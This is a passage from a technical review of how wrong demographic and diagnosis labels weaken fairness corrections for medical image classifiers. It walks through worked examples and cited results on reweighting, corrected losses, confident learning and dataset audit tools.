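| True members of B, share of weight after balancing by group size | 50% | 25.6% | 51.6% |

In the middle column, a 10% error rate halves the measured gap. The last column is closer to the Michigan records, which missed many Black children but rarely listed other children as Black. In that column, everyone recorded as B belongs to B, so the measured gap stays close to the true gap even though more of B's patients are misrecorded. But if the hospital mainly misrecords patients of mixed race, the measured TPR describes only correctly recorded patients.

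Merging groups can hide a gap in a similar way, even if every label is right. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) divided patients into three skin-tone groups and then into six. With six groups, the TPR gaps were 8 to 11 percentage points larger in three networks. Part of the increase could be due to chance, because smaller groups give less stable rates and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

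### Weights that go to the wrong patients

Balancing by group size should give group B half of the total weight. With 10% errors in each group, the patients recorded as B get half, but half of that goes to the 90 patients from A who are recorded as B. The true members of B receive only 25.6% of the total weight. They would receive 34% with 5% errors and 17% with 20% errors. With 50% errors, the recorded group is random, and B's share falls to 10%, the same as with no weights.

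In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) assume that each combination of outcome label and group forms a symmetric cloud of points, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Under these assumptions, they prove that weighting cases and discarding cases give the same worst-group accuracy. That accuracy falls steadily as errors in the group labels become more common, and matches that of ordinary training when 50% of the labels are wrong.

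They also retrained the last layer of real networks with random errors in the group labels, but chose the settings using a set without those errors. The last column of the table shows RAD, which gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong and uses no group labels in training.

| Accuracy in the worst group | No correction | Group weights, no errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | RAD |
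|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.3% | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.4% | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Coloured digits | 91.8% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | 87.4% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 92.5% |

On MultiNLI, errors in 10% of the labels removed nearly all the benefit. Results on Waterbirds barely changed because the retraining images already showed each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so there was no background imbalance to correct.

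The CelebA result is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the benefit that remains when labels are wrong comes from balancing hair color rather than from the group labels. Giving blond and non-blond portraits equal weight, without using the person's sex, already reached 73.9%. Group labels added 12.2 points to that when they were correct, but only 4.8 when 20% were wrong.

Stromberg and colleagues conclude that a developer who doubts the group labels should ignore them and use a method such as RAD. That advice depends on reliable outcome labels, which here are the diagnoses. They warn that even a few wrong outcome labels can badly damage two-stage methods like RAD. In their other paper, *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections*, wrong outcome labels made RAD's performance collapse on CelebA, while group weights still worked well. Chest X-ray collections with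 software-made labels probably have too many wrong diagnoses for RAD to be the safer choice.

GroupDRO is affected somewhat differently because it sets its weights from the groups' losses. If the true losses are 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B, the middle column of the first table gives recorded losses of about 0.31 and 0.55, so the algorithm shifts weight towards B more slowly. Unlike fixed weights, its weights keep shifting as long as the recorded losses differ, which can make up for some of the label errors. But even if it put all the weight on recorded B, half of that weight would still go to patients from A.

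### A test on chest X-rays

No medical-image experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have deliberately corrupted patients' recorded sex or race. In the closest experiment, from *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) corrupted the labels of a different attribute. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert images selected so that the presence or absence of a pacemaker usually matched the diagnosis. This shortcut worked for 95% of the training images from one sex and 80% from the other. They built similar shortcuts into handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and online comments, then tested all the networks on data without the shortcuts.

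The researchers defined four groups by combining the shortcut attribute with the outcome label, and assigned between 1% and 50% of training cases to the wrong group. GroupDRO and balanced resampling got worse once more than 10% of cases were in the wrong group, but they still beat ordinary training. This is consistent with the coin-toss result, because with four groups a label that is right half the time still carries information. Methods that build the groups into the network, such as a separate classification layer for each group, often did worse than ordinary training at every error rate, though separate layers helped on the X-rays.

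Choosing the wrong groups did more harm than mislabeling the right ones. In the X-ray task, the pacemaker shortcut caused the network's accuracy to differ between the sexes, but a developer who saw that difference might naturally try to balance the data by sex. The table gives accuracy in the worse-off group of the second attribute (sex, in the X-ray task), averaged over the four datasets and over GroupDRO and resampling.

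| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy in the worse-off group |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| Second attribute, such as sex, labels correct | 69.4% |
| Shortcut and outcome label, labels correct | 77.9% |
| Shortcut and outcome label, half the group labels wrong | 74.1% |

The experiment covers only shortcuts, and the researchers knew what the shortcut was because they had created it. But it suggests that checking the cause of a gap can be more useful than cleaning the demographic records.

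### Why exact equality can withstand random errors

Adversarial debiasing and fairness penalties try to make features or scores look the same in every group. In principle, they can succeed even with wrong labels. Suppose there are two groups and the errors are unrelated to the features once the true group is known. Each recorded group is then a mixture of the two true groups, and for any set of feature values

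P(features | recorded A) − P(features | recorded B) = (1 − α − β) × [P(features | A) − P(features | B)]

If the left side is zero for every set of values, the difference between the true groups must also be zero, unless α + β = 1. Features that contain no information about the recorded group therefore contain none about the true group. Equalized odds requires this comparison among patients with the same outcome label. The same argument works for those patients if the errors are also random among them.

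Training never achieves exact equality, and when labels are wrong, the true difference between groups can be larger than the measured one. If the measured difference is at most ε, the true difference is at most ε / (1 − α − β), where α and β are the fractions of patients recorded as A and B who belong to the other group. With 900 patients in A, 100 in B and 10% of each group mislabeled, 1 − α − β is 0.488, so a measured difference of 2 points allows a true difference of about 4.

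Wrong labels also reduce the pressure to remove the difference. In the earlier adversary example, discarding group information raised the task loss by 0.15 and the adversary's loss from 0.11 to 0.69, so training would discard the information if λ was above about 0.26. With groups of equal size and 20% random label errors, even an adversary that always identified the true group could not get its loss below 0.50. Discarding the information would then raise that loss by only 0.19, and λ would have to be above about 0.78.

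A mean-matching penalty weakens even faster because it squares the gap. With 20% errors in equal groups, the measured gap is 60% of the true one, so the penalty is 36% of what it would be with correct labels. A λ of 5 then has the effect of a λ of 1.8. With 40% errors, it has the effect of a λ of 0.2, and in the earlier comparison of three networks, training would select the one with the large gap.

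*FairSplit* (2026), a method that adds a fairness term to training, provides some evidence from celebrity portraits. Ordinary training left a gap of 52.8 points between groups in positive predictions. The method reduced the gap to 28.3 when 10% of the group labels were wrong, but with 30% wrong the gap was 53.1, no better than ordinary training. Missing labels did much less harm. The gap was 21.8 with 10% of the labels removed and 28.0 with 30% removed, about the same as with 10% wrong. A developer using such a method may therefore do better to leave a doubtful label blank than to guess, as long as the blanks aren't concentrated among particular patients.

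*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) presents a method that compresses a training set into a few images per class. It reports a more gradual decline in the method's benefit as group labels became less accurate.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is a different case because the recorded group affects the decision itself. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of sick patients in A and 68% in B at a shared threshold, and the scores form bell curves of equal width. Using the records with 900 and 100 patients and 10% errors, a developer sets separate thresholds that give a measured TPR of 80% in both recorded groups. The threshold for recorded B is too high for the true members of B because half of the patients used to set it came from A. A tenth of B's patients will also get A's threshold. The measured gap would be zero, but the true TPRs would be about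 81% in A and 74% in B, so the correction would remove only about half of the true gap.

Such thresholds can still be better than none. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof by Awasthi and colleagues that, under certain independence assumptions, adjusting decisions by recorded group does not increase fairness violations.

### Errors that depend on the image

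The argument for exact equality fails when the recorded group depends on the image. Suppose a program judges skin type by the brightness of a photograph. The classifier finds disease more often in patients with lighter skin, but also in dim photographs. Each skin type has 100 sick patients.

| Sick patients flagged | Bright photograph, recorded as lighter skin | Dim photograph, recorded as darker skin | All |
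|---|---|---|---|
| Truly lighter skin | 60 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 78 of 100 |
| Truly darker skin | 10 of 20 | 52 of 80 | 62 of 100 |
| Both | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

The measured TPR is 70% in both recorded groups, but the true rates are 78% and 62%. If the label errors had been random, at the same rate of 20%, the measured gap would have been 9.6 points. Here the label errors depend on the lighting, which also affects the classifier, and the two effects cancel. A penalty on the measured TPR gap would have nothing to correct. The same mechanism can also create a false gap between skin types if the classifier treats both equally but does better in dim photographs.

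Lamy and colleagues leave errors of this kind to future work, but such errors are likely whenever software assigns the group. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) recommends assigning skin types automatically, and notes that classifiers for this task exceed 95% balanced accuracy on outside data. That accuracy doesn't rule out serious problems. If 5% of patients are mislabeled in each of two groups, one of 900 and one of 100, about a third of the patients recorded in the smaller group belong to the larger one. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors occur in photographs that are hard to diagnose.

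*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) tested inferred race labels on FaceForensics++, a collection of face videos. CLIP, a general model that links images and text, predicted the labels. Training directly on them worked less well than the paper's own method for handling label errors and did not guarantee fairness for the true groups.

### Methods that use the error rates

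For two groups with random errors, Lamy and colleagues propose requiring a smaller gap on the recorded groups. If the factor is 0.488, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points should require a measured gap of at most 5 × 0.488 = 2.4 points. Any training method with an adjustable limit on the gap can do this. However, so small a gap is hard to measure. If 15% of the patients are sick, the 180 patients recorded as B include only 27 sick ones, and a measured TPR of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

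Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, instead estimate the true rates and apply the fairness requirement to those. Their method needs a table of error rates giving the probability that a patient from one group has another group on record. It can handle more than two groups. Suppose the classifier flags 270 of the 900 patients in A and 10 of the 100 in B. With 10% errors, the records show 244 flagged patients among 820 in A and 36 among 180 in B, which is 29.8% and 20%. The method then reverses the mixing:

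flagged patients truly in B = (0.9 × 36 − 0.1 × 244) / 0.8 = 10

patients truly in B = (0.9 × 180 − 0.1 × 820) / 0.8 = 100

This recovers the true rate of 10%. During training, the program rejects any classifier whose lowest estimated group rate is too small a fraction of the highest.

For a small group, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rate. With the same counts, the estimated rate for B would be 13.6% if the developer assumed that 8% of records were wrong instead of 10%, and 4% if the developer assumed 12%. Celis and colleagues prove for two groups that the possible violation grows in proportion to the mistake in the assumed error rates, but the effect can still be large when one group greatly outnumbers the other, as in this example.

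Wang and colleagues make weaker assumptions about the errors. They prove that if a classifier satisfies a fairness requirement on the recorded groups, it violates that requirement on each true group by at most the total variation distance between the true group's data and the recorded group's data. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event. If a group's recorded size equals its true size, the distance is at most the share of its members whose recorded group is wrong.

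The bound also covers errors that depend on the image. In the photograph example, both recorded groups have the overall TPR of 70%, and 20% of each true group is misrecorded. Each true group's TPR can therefore be at most 20 points below the overall rate, and the actual shortfall for darker skin is 8 points. But a group's recorded and true sizes often differ, and the distance can then exceed the error rate. With 900 patients in A, 100 in B and 10% of each group misrecorded, recorded B has 180 members, and the distance for B can be as high as 50 points.

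Wang and colleagues use this result to build two training methods. The simpler one requires the classifier to be fair for every distribution of patients within the permitted distance of each recorded group. It needs only an upper limit on the distance, but it guards against many situations that will never occur.

The other method, soft group assignment, uses a small extra dataset containing both recorded and true groups:

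1. The extra data give the probability of each true group for a patient with a given recorded group. For example, a patient recorded as B might have a 50% chance of belonging to A.
2. These probabilities don't reveal whether the misrecorded patients are the ones the classifier flags. The program therefore considers every way of dividing flagged and unflagged patients between the true groups that fits the probabilities.
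3. It finds the division that makes the classifier look least fair.
4. It adjusts the classifier to reduce the violation under that division, then repeats the search.

Wang and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method finds a nearly optimal solution, but that version can take too much computation to use. The practical version doesn't have the same guarantee.

### Comparisons on tables of personal data

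The experiments on these methods used tables of personal data, not images. Wang and colleagues predicted income and credit default with 10% to 50% of group labels wrong. Simply enforcing fairness on the recorded groups led to larger violations for the true groups as more labels were wrong. Both of their methods met the fairness requirement on average at every error rate, but they made more prediction errors than this simple approach, especially the method that considers every nearby distribution. Meeting the requirement doesn't show that a classifier is useful, since one that predicts "no" for everyone also meets it. The violations were also small to begin with. Without any correction, the largest was 2.3 points for income and 2.6 for credit.

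Celis and colleagues compared several methods on the same income data, with 30% of women recorded as men and 10% of men recorded as women. Each ratio in the table is the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means the rates are equal.

| | Accuracy | Ratio of positive rates | Ratio of FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Similar FPRs on recorded groups | 76% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
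| Lamy and colleagues, measured gap up to 0.10 | 78% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Lamy and colleagues, measured gap up to 0.04 | 67% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues, soft assignment | 70% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Celis and colleagues, similar positive rates | 76% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Celis and colleagues, similar FPRs | 77% | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The method of Celis and colleagues gives the best combination of accuracy and fairness in most of their tests, but its advantage is less clear than it looks. Using the recorded groups without correcting for errors did nearly as well on the ratio of positive rates, and the ratios for both approaches varied widely between runs. An accuracy of 76% is also no better than predicting a low income for everyone, since only 24% of people in the data have a high income. The researchers measured fairness on test data with the same kind of errors in the group labels, and such errors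 tend to make gaps look smaller.

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, avoided this last problem by measuring fairness with people's true sex. They compared 14 classifiers on four tasks: predicting public health insurance, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission of diabetes patients. They flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability of 0.1 to 0.9 and ran each test ten times.

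| Type of classifier | Number tested | Consistently good |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness correction | 2 | None |
| Correction that trusts the group labels | 7 | Reweighing, and a method that enforces a limit on the gap |
| Correction designed for wrong group labels | 3 | One that adds privacy-protecting noise to the labels |
| Correction that uses no group labels | 2 | Adversarially reweighted learning |

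Both of Wang and colleagues' methods had poor accuracy at every error rate, and in some tasks even when the labels were correct. Kamiran and Calders' simple reweighing scheme did better, so a method designed for wrong labels isn't necessarily the best choice when labels are wrong. The study did not include Celis and colleagues' method because that method's software didn't support the fairness measure used.

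That measure averages the difference in TPR and the difference in FPR, so it would give a perfect score even if one group's TPR were 10 points lower and its FPR 10 points higher. The range of label error rates is also less demanding than it appears. Flipping 90% of the labels is equivalent to flipping 10% and swapping the names of the groups, which makes no difference to reweighing. At 50%, the labels are random, so reweighing can't gain anything from them. It still scored well at that rate, which suggests that some of the tasks had little unfairness to correct.

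The success of adversarially reweighted learning may not carry over to medical images, since it did no better than balancing by group size on chest X-rays. Ghosh and colleagues point out that developers need some accurate demographic labels to check a classifier, even if they train it without any.

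## Methods that allow for wrong labels

Developers can try to correct for wrong diagnoses during training, or try to find and replace them. As with errors in demographic labels, most corrections require developers to know how often the records are wrong in each group, which they can't determine from the records alone.

### Two populations with the same records

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and 300 patients in each group have an X-ray that shows a shadow on the lung. Doctors recorded disease in 240 of these patients in A, all correctly, but in only 120 in B. Patients without a shadow are all healthy and have no disease on record. At least two explanations fit the records for group B.

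| 300 patients in B with a shadow | B is healthier | B is underdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sick | 120 | 240 |
| Sick patients whom doctors missed | 0 | 120, at random |
| Recorded as sick | 120 | 120 |
| Recorded as healthy | 180 | 180 |
| Score that ordinary training gives them | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correct score | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The images and labels are the same in both accounts, so any calculation based on them gives the same result, however many patients the dataset contains. Let e be the share of sick patients in B whom doctors missed. If they missed patients at random,

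recorded disease rate = (1 − e) × true disease rate

Among patients in B with a shadow, the recorded rate is 40%. The true rate can't exceed 100%, so e can be anything from 0 to 60%. It is 0 if the labels are correct, 50% if a shadow means the same in both groups, and 60% if everyone in B with a shadow is sick.

Jones and Glocker conclude that every method for reducing or measuring bias relies on assumptions about how the data arose. Some of these are ethical assumptions about which differences between groups a classifier should preserve.

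Correct labels can replace the assumption about e. Of the 180 patients in B with a shadow and no recorded disease, none are sick under the first account and 120 are sick under the second. Giving a reliable second test to ten of these patients, chosen at random, would almost certainly show which account is right. Differences between accounts are usually smaller in practice, so real audits need more patients.

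### A loss corrected for known error rates

In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang and colleagues adapt a corrected loss that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013, giving each group its own error rates. The method needs the images, the recorded diagnoses, each patient's group and two numbers per group. One is e, the share of sick patients recorded as healthy, and the other is f, the share of healthy patients recorded as sick. If L(1) and L(0) are the ordinary losses for a label of 1 and a label of 0, the corrected losses are

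recorded positive: [(1 − f) × L(1) − e × L(0)] / (1 − e − f)

recorded negative: [(1 − e) × L(0) − f × L(1)] / (1 − e − f)

For example, suppose e is 30%, f is 10% and a patient's score is 0.8. The ordinary cross-entropy is 0.22 for a label of 1 and 1.61 for a label of 0. The corrected loss is −0.47 if the record is positive and 1.84 if it is negative. On average, the errors cancel out:

truly sick: 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.84 = 0.22

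truly healthy: 0.1 × (−0.47) + 0.9 × 1.84 = 1.61

The corrected loss is the loss that correct labels would give, so using it trains the model to predict the true condition. The developer can also use it to compare models on validation data with wrong labels.

In the simplest case, where all the errors are missed diagnoses and e is 50%, the correction counts each recorded positive as two and subtracts one from the negatives. Group B's 120 positives and 180 negatives become 240 positives and 60 negatives, and a shadow gets a score of 0.80. That score is correct if B is underdiagnosed, but it is twice the correct score if B is healthier. If B is underdiagnosed but the developer assumes an e of 30%, the score is 0.57, so the method corrects less than half of the error.

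Small mistakes in estimating e and f matter most when label errors are common, because the corrected loss is divided by 1 − e − f, which is then close to zero. When e is 55% and f is 35%, the loss for a recorded positive is 6.5 × L(1) − 5.5 × L(0). If the developer estimates e at 50% instead, the multipliers fall to 4.3 and 3.3.

The formula also assumes that errors don't depend on the image. Suppose half of B's shadows are large and half are small, and 80% of patients with each kind are sick. Doctors miss 20% of the sick patients with large shadows and 80% of those with small ones, so e averages 50%.

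| | Large shadow (150 patients) | Small shadow (150 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sick | 120 | 120 |
| Recorded as sick | 96 | 24 |
| Score without correction | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Score corrected with e = 50% | close to 1 | 0.32 |
| Correct score | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The corrected scores for large shadows are too high, even though the average error rate is exactly right. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still misses everyone with a small shadow.

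The negative terms in the corrected loss can also cause a deep network to overfit. For a recorded positive in the earlier example, the loss is −0.47 at a score of 0.8 and −2.29 at 0.99, and it has no lower limit. A network that memorises which patients have a positive record can therefore keep lowering its loss without learning more about the disease. Wang and colleagues used logistic regression, which has far fewer parameters than a deep network, but an image classifier would probably need early stopping or strong regularisation.

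### Peer loss

Peer loss, which Wang and colleagues take from Liu and Guo (2020), measures how much better the scores match the labels than they would by chance. For each patient, it is the ordinary loss minus α times the loss for a mismatched pair, which combines one random patient's score with another random patient's label. Wang and colleagues draw both random patients from the original patient's group and divide the result by 1 − e − f for that group.

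Suppose half of the patients in a group are sick, e is 30% and f is 10%. A classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% is wrong about 10% of patients but disagrees with 26% of their labels. It disagrees with 50% of randomly mismatched labels. With α = 1, the peer loss measured in disagreements is 26% − 50% = −24%, and dividing by 1 − e − f = 0.6 gives −40%. In a group with correct labels, the same classifier would also get 10% − 50% = −40%, so wrong labels no longer make one group look harder to classify than another.

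The attraction is that a developer needs only the sum of e and f in each group, not each rate separately. But this holds only if exactly half of each group is sick. Otherwise α also has to change, and the paper's formula for it simplifies to

α = (e − f) / (share recorded as healthy − share recorded as sick)

A developer who knows both the sum and the difference of e and f knows both rates, so the advantage disappears. In the invented group B, 88% of patients are recorded as healthy and 12% as sick. The right α is 0 if B is healthier and 0.66 if B is underdiagnosed.

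Wang and colleagues instead tried values of α from 0 to 2 on a tenth of the training data and kept the best one, which was 0.3 for their census data. They report that accuracy and fairness followed the same trends on validation data as on test data. We can't rely on this in general, because recorded labels from group B would give the same α under both accounts. Peer loss fails in the same way as the corrected loss when errors depend on the image, because both use one pair of error rates for the whole group.

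### Estimating error rates with confident learning

Confident learning estimates the error rates from the recorded labels themselves. It takes the images, labels and groups, and produces a list of suspect labels and an estimate of e and f for each group:

1. Train a classifier on the recorded labels and use it to score every patient, preferably with a model that did not train on that patient.
2. In each group, calculate the average predicted probability of disease among recorded positives, and the average predicted probability of health among recorded negatives. These are the thresholds for a confident prediction.
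3. Count the patients whose label disagrees with a confident prediction, and those whose label agrees with one.
4. Scale the counts up to all patients with that recorded label and calculate the error rates.

Suppose a group has 800 recorded negatives. The classifier predicts with high confidence that 600 are healthy and 40 are sick, and has low confidence in the rest. Applying the rate of 40 out of 640 to all 800 gives an estimated 50 missed diagnoses. If the same steps find 10 false diagnoses among 200 recorded positives, the group has an estimated 190 + 50 = 240 sick patients, and the estimate of e is 50 / 240 = 21%.

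Confident learning can't solve the identification problem. It treats uncertainty about the image as evidence of a wrong label. In the invented group B, a classifier that has learned the records perfectly gives every patient with a shadow a score of 0.40. The threshold is the average score of recorded positives, which is also 0.40, so the method counts all 180 recorded negatives with a shadow as missed diagnoses. It estimates e as 60% under both accounts, although the true value is 0 under one and 50% under the other. In practice the scores would vary and the estimate would be lower, but it would still be the same under both accounts.

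A method that looks for wrong labels by comparing them with a classifier's predictions misses errors that follow a pattern the classifier can learn. If doctors miss nearly every small shadow, the classifier learns to label small shadows as healthy. Its predictions then agree with the wrong labels, so the method doesn't flag them.

### Tests with errors added to the training labels

Wang and colleagues tested the corrections on tables of personal data, not images. In each group they flipped 10% to 55% of the training labels, with different rates for positives and negatives, and left the test labels unchanged. Every classifier had to meet an equalized-odds requirement. The table gives the largest gap in TPR or FPR between groups, in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

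| | Income, two groups | Arrests, four groups | Credit, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct training labels | 0.5; 83.8% | 5.9; 66.0% | 0.7; 74.5% |
| Wrong labels, no correction | 8.4; 76.1% | 12.9; 53.7% | 2.7; 70.5% |
| Corrected loss, true error rates | 1.5; 81.2% | 0.9; 65.7% | 11.8; 68.5% |
| Corrected loss, estimated rates | 1.4; 76.0% | 2.5; 58.8% | 11.1; 71.5% |
| Peer loss, true error rates | 1.2; 77.0% | 1.4; 60.3% | 0.0; 70.0% |
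| Peer loss, estimated rates | 1.7; 75.1% | 1.4; 57.6% | 1.6; 70.5% |

With the true error rates, the corrected loss recovered most of the lost accuracy on the income and arrest data and nearly closed the gaps. With rates estimated by confident learning, the gaps stayed small but most of the accuracy gain disappeared. On the income data, accuracy was again no better than predicting a low income for everyone. The gap of 0.0 on the credit data is no more impressive, because about 70% of the people are good credit risks and a classifier that approved everyone would have the same result. The credit dataset has only 1,000 people, which may explain why the corrected loss did so badly there.

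The tests also don't show how much of the improvement came from the corrected loss, because both methods used a corrected fairness requirement as well. That requirement depends on the paper's flawed formula for true rates.

A second experiment better shows what happens when a developer misjudges the error rates. Wang and colleagues applied the corrected loss with estimated rates to the income data without adding any errors. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0%, and the gap grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points. With peer loss, accuracy was 81.2% and the gap was 3.8 points. The original labels may contain some errors, but on this evidence, correcting labels that are mostly right can make a classifier less accurate and less fair.

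The paper proves that the extra loss grows at most in proportion to the error in the estimated rates. The proof assumes that the estimates approach the true rates as the dataset grows, but confident learning's estimates for the invented group B do not.

### How cleaning can delete the wrong patients

A common shortcut is to delete the training cases with the highest loss, because a good classifier's loss should be highest on wrong labels. This can also remove a minority group's sick patients, since loss is high for correctly labeled patients of a kind that is rare in the training data.

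Suppose a dataset has 900 patients in group A, 45 of them mislabeled, and 100 correctly labeled patients in group B. Twenty patients in B are sick, but their disease looks different than it does in A. The classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 0.10 for the mislabeled patients in A, for a loss of 2.30, and 0.05 for the sick patients in B, for a loss of 3.00. A developer who deletes the 50 cases with the highest loss removes all 20 sick patients in B before any of the mislabeled patients in A.

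The cleaning raises the share of correct labels from 95.5% to 98.4%, but it leaves no sick patients from B in the data. A network that can tell the groups apart will therefore learn to predict that no one in B is sick. If the developer cleans the test data in the same way, testing will not reveal the resulting missed diagnoses.

Sending suspect cases to an expert is safer than deleting them. The developer should at least count how many cases the procedure removes from each combination of group and recorded diagnosis.

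### Evidence from image segmentation

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test on images. Segmentation differs from diagnosis, which gives the whole image a single label, because it labels every pixel. One image therefore provides thousands of labels, and most errors lie along the edge of the outline.

One experiment used 30,000 face images and shrank the outlines for some of the women but none of the men. Overlap was measured as the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. Raising the share of women with wrong outlines from 50% to 75% increased the true gap in overlap between men and women from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The gap measured against the wrong outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, so an audit using those outlines would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

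Their alternative audit uses confident learning to count the pixels where the network's confident prediction differs from the outline. For women, it marked 3.1% of the outlined area as suspect when no errors were added, 9.3% when a quarter of the women had wrong outlines, and 15.0% when half did. The men's figure stayed around 3%. The audit also correctly showed that the outlines were too small. But when all the women's outlines were wrong, both signals weakened because the network had learned the errors.

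Before the researchers added any errors, the audit marked 13.9% of the outlined area as suspect in photographs of skin lesions on lighter skin, and 27.2% on darker skin. Parikh and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from the annotators rather than from images that are harder to outline.

They also propose a correction in which the network learns a separate outlining style for each group during training. In use, it draws every outline in the style of one reference group that the developer believes has better labels. The table gives the average overlap with the correct outlines and the gap between groups in points. In the face data, half of the women had wrong outlines. In the skin data, half of the images of darker skin had outlines from annotators who draw loosely.

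| | Faces | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1%; 5.5 | 81.7%; 19.6 |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 93.0%; 5.7 | 79.8%; 13.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 92.4%; 6.7 | 80.3%; 13.9 |
| Loss designed to resist wrong labels | 92.3%; 6.6 | 80.0%; 14.6 |
| Reference group chosen by the researchers | 96.8%; 0.5 | 85.8%; 6.7 |
| Reference group chosen by lowest loss | 93.7%; 4.2 | 87.4%; 6.2 |

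None of the standard methods narrowed the gap on faces. They narrowed it on skin lesions but lowered the average overlap. Only the reference-group method narrowed the gap and raised average overlap on both datasets. It still reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points when all the women's outlines were wrong.

This success depends on having a group with good labels and knowing which one it is. Parikh and colleagues point out that the group with the lowest average loss may have images that are easier to classify, so choosing a group this way can pick one without good labels. They recommend having an expert check the choice. If every group has biased labels, the method reproduces the bias.

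A version for diagnosis would score patients in B as if they belonged to A, which requires the stronger assumption that the same image implies the same risk in both groups. In the invented example, it would give a shadow in B a score of 0.80, which is right only if B is underdiagnosed.

### Tools that examine the dataset

AEquity, the method mentioned earlier for deciding from a small sample which X-rays to collect, can also indicate that a developer should change the outcome measure. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) train a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' data. They estimate how many examples each group needs for a given outcome from how quickly the network's error falls as the sample grows. They express this number as a base-2 logarithm, so a difference of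 1 means twice as many examples.

If two groups with the same recorded outcome have clearly different values, the outcome may mean different things in each group, and the developer should look for an outcome with a smaller difference. Otherwise, the tool compares the separate values with the value for both groups combined. If the combined value is no higher than the separate ones, the developer should probably collect data from equal numbers of patients in each group. If it is higher, the developer should probably concentrate on the disadvantaged group, whose patients are more varied.

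The best evidence on outcomes comes from insurance data. Earlier research had found that using health costs to measure need disadvantages Black patients. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the AEquity values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47, equivalent to about 39% more examples for one group. The difference was no longer significant when Gulamali and colleagues measured need by the number of active chronic conditions. They could thus use AEquity to identify the better measure from 1,024 patients, but only because that measure had been recorded.

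On chest X-rays, AEquity reduced the gap in AUROC between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. For consolidation, the gap narrowed, but the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients. With a larger network, AEquity's advantage over balanced data was small for most findings. The AUROC for pneumonia rose from 0.771 to 0.784 in Black patients, but the AUROC for pneumothorax fell slightly in both groups.

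These results concern the advice to collect more data. Gulamali and colleagues did not test whether AEquity can detect wrong labels on X-rays, because they had no more reliable labels to compare with. AEquity would also give the same values for both accounts of the invented group B. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that when AEquity finds distorted labels, someone has to obtain better ones.

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), looks for hidden bias in training data by identifying possible shortcuts. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) presented it in a preprint, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, and ICT&health covered it in July 2026 in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*. For each recorded attribute, such as age or hospital, G-AUDIT measures utility, the strength of the attribute's link to the label, and detectability,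 how well a model can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute with high values for both is a likely shortcut.

On 25,331 images of skin lesions, the attributes with the highest combination of detectability and utility were the year of the image and its original height and width, probably because they reveal the camera or clinic. Skin type had a detectability of 0.42 but a utility of 0.000, so it had practically no link to the recorded diagnosis.

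G-AUDIT takes the labels as given, so a low utility doesn't mean that the labels are right. If one group had more cancer but doctors missed the excess, the recorded rates would be equal and the utility of group membership would be zero. A developer could still use the tool to help look for label errors, since Drenkow and colleagues allow any attribute of the data collection process. A strong link between the diagnosis and the radiologist's name or the version of the labelling software would be a reason to check those labels.

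### Relabelling a sample from each group

Experts can relabel a random sample from each group to provide the information that the other methods have to assume. The developer samples separately from the recorded positives and the recorded negatives in each group. The experts then label each patient without seeing the recorded label or the patient's group, ideally using better evidence than the original image, such as a CT scan or a biopsy.

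Suppose a group has 200 recorded positives and 800 recorded negatives, and experts check 100 of each. They confirm 90 of the positives and find disease in 5 of the negatives. The group has an estimated 180 + 40 = 220 sick patients, and e, the share of them recorded as negative, is 40 / 220 = 18%. But finding 5 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so e could be from about 9% to 33%. Missed diagnoses are hard to count because they are scattered among many healthy patients.

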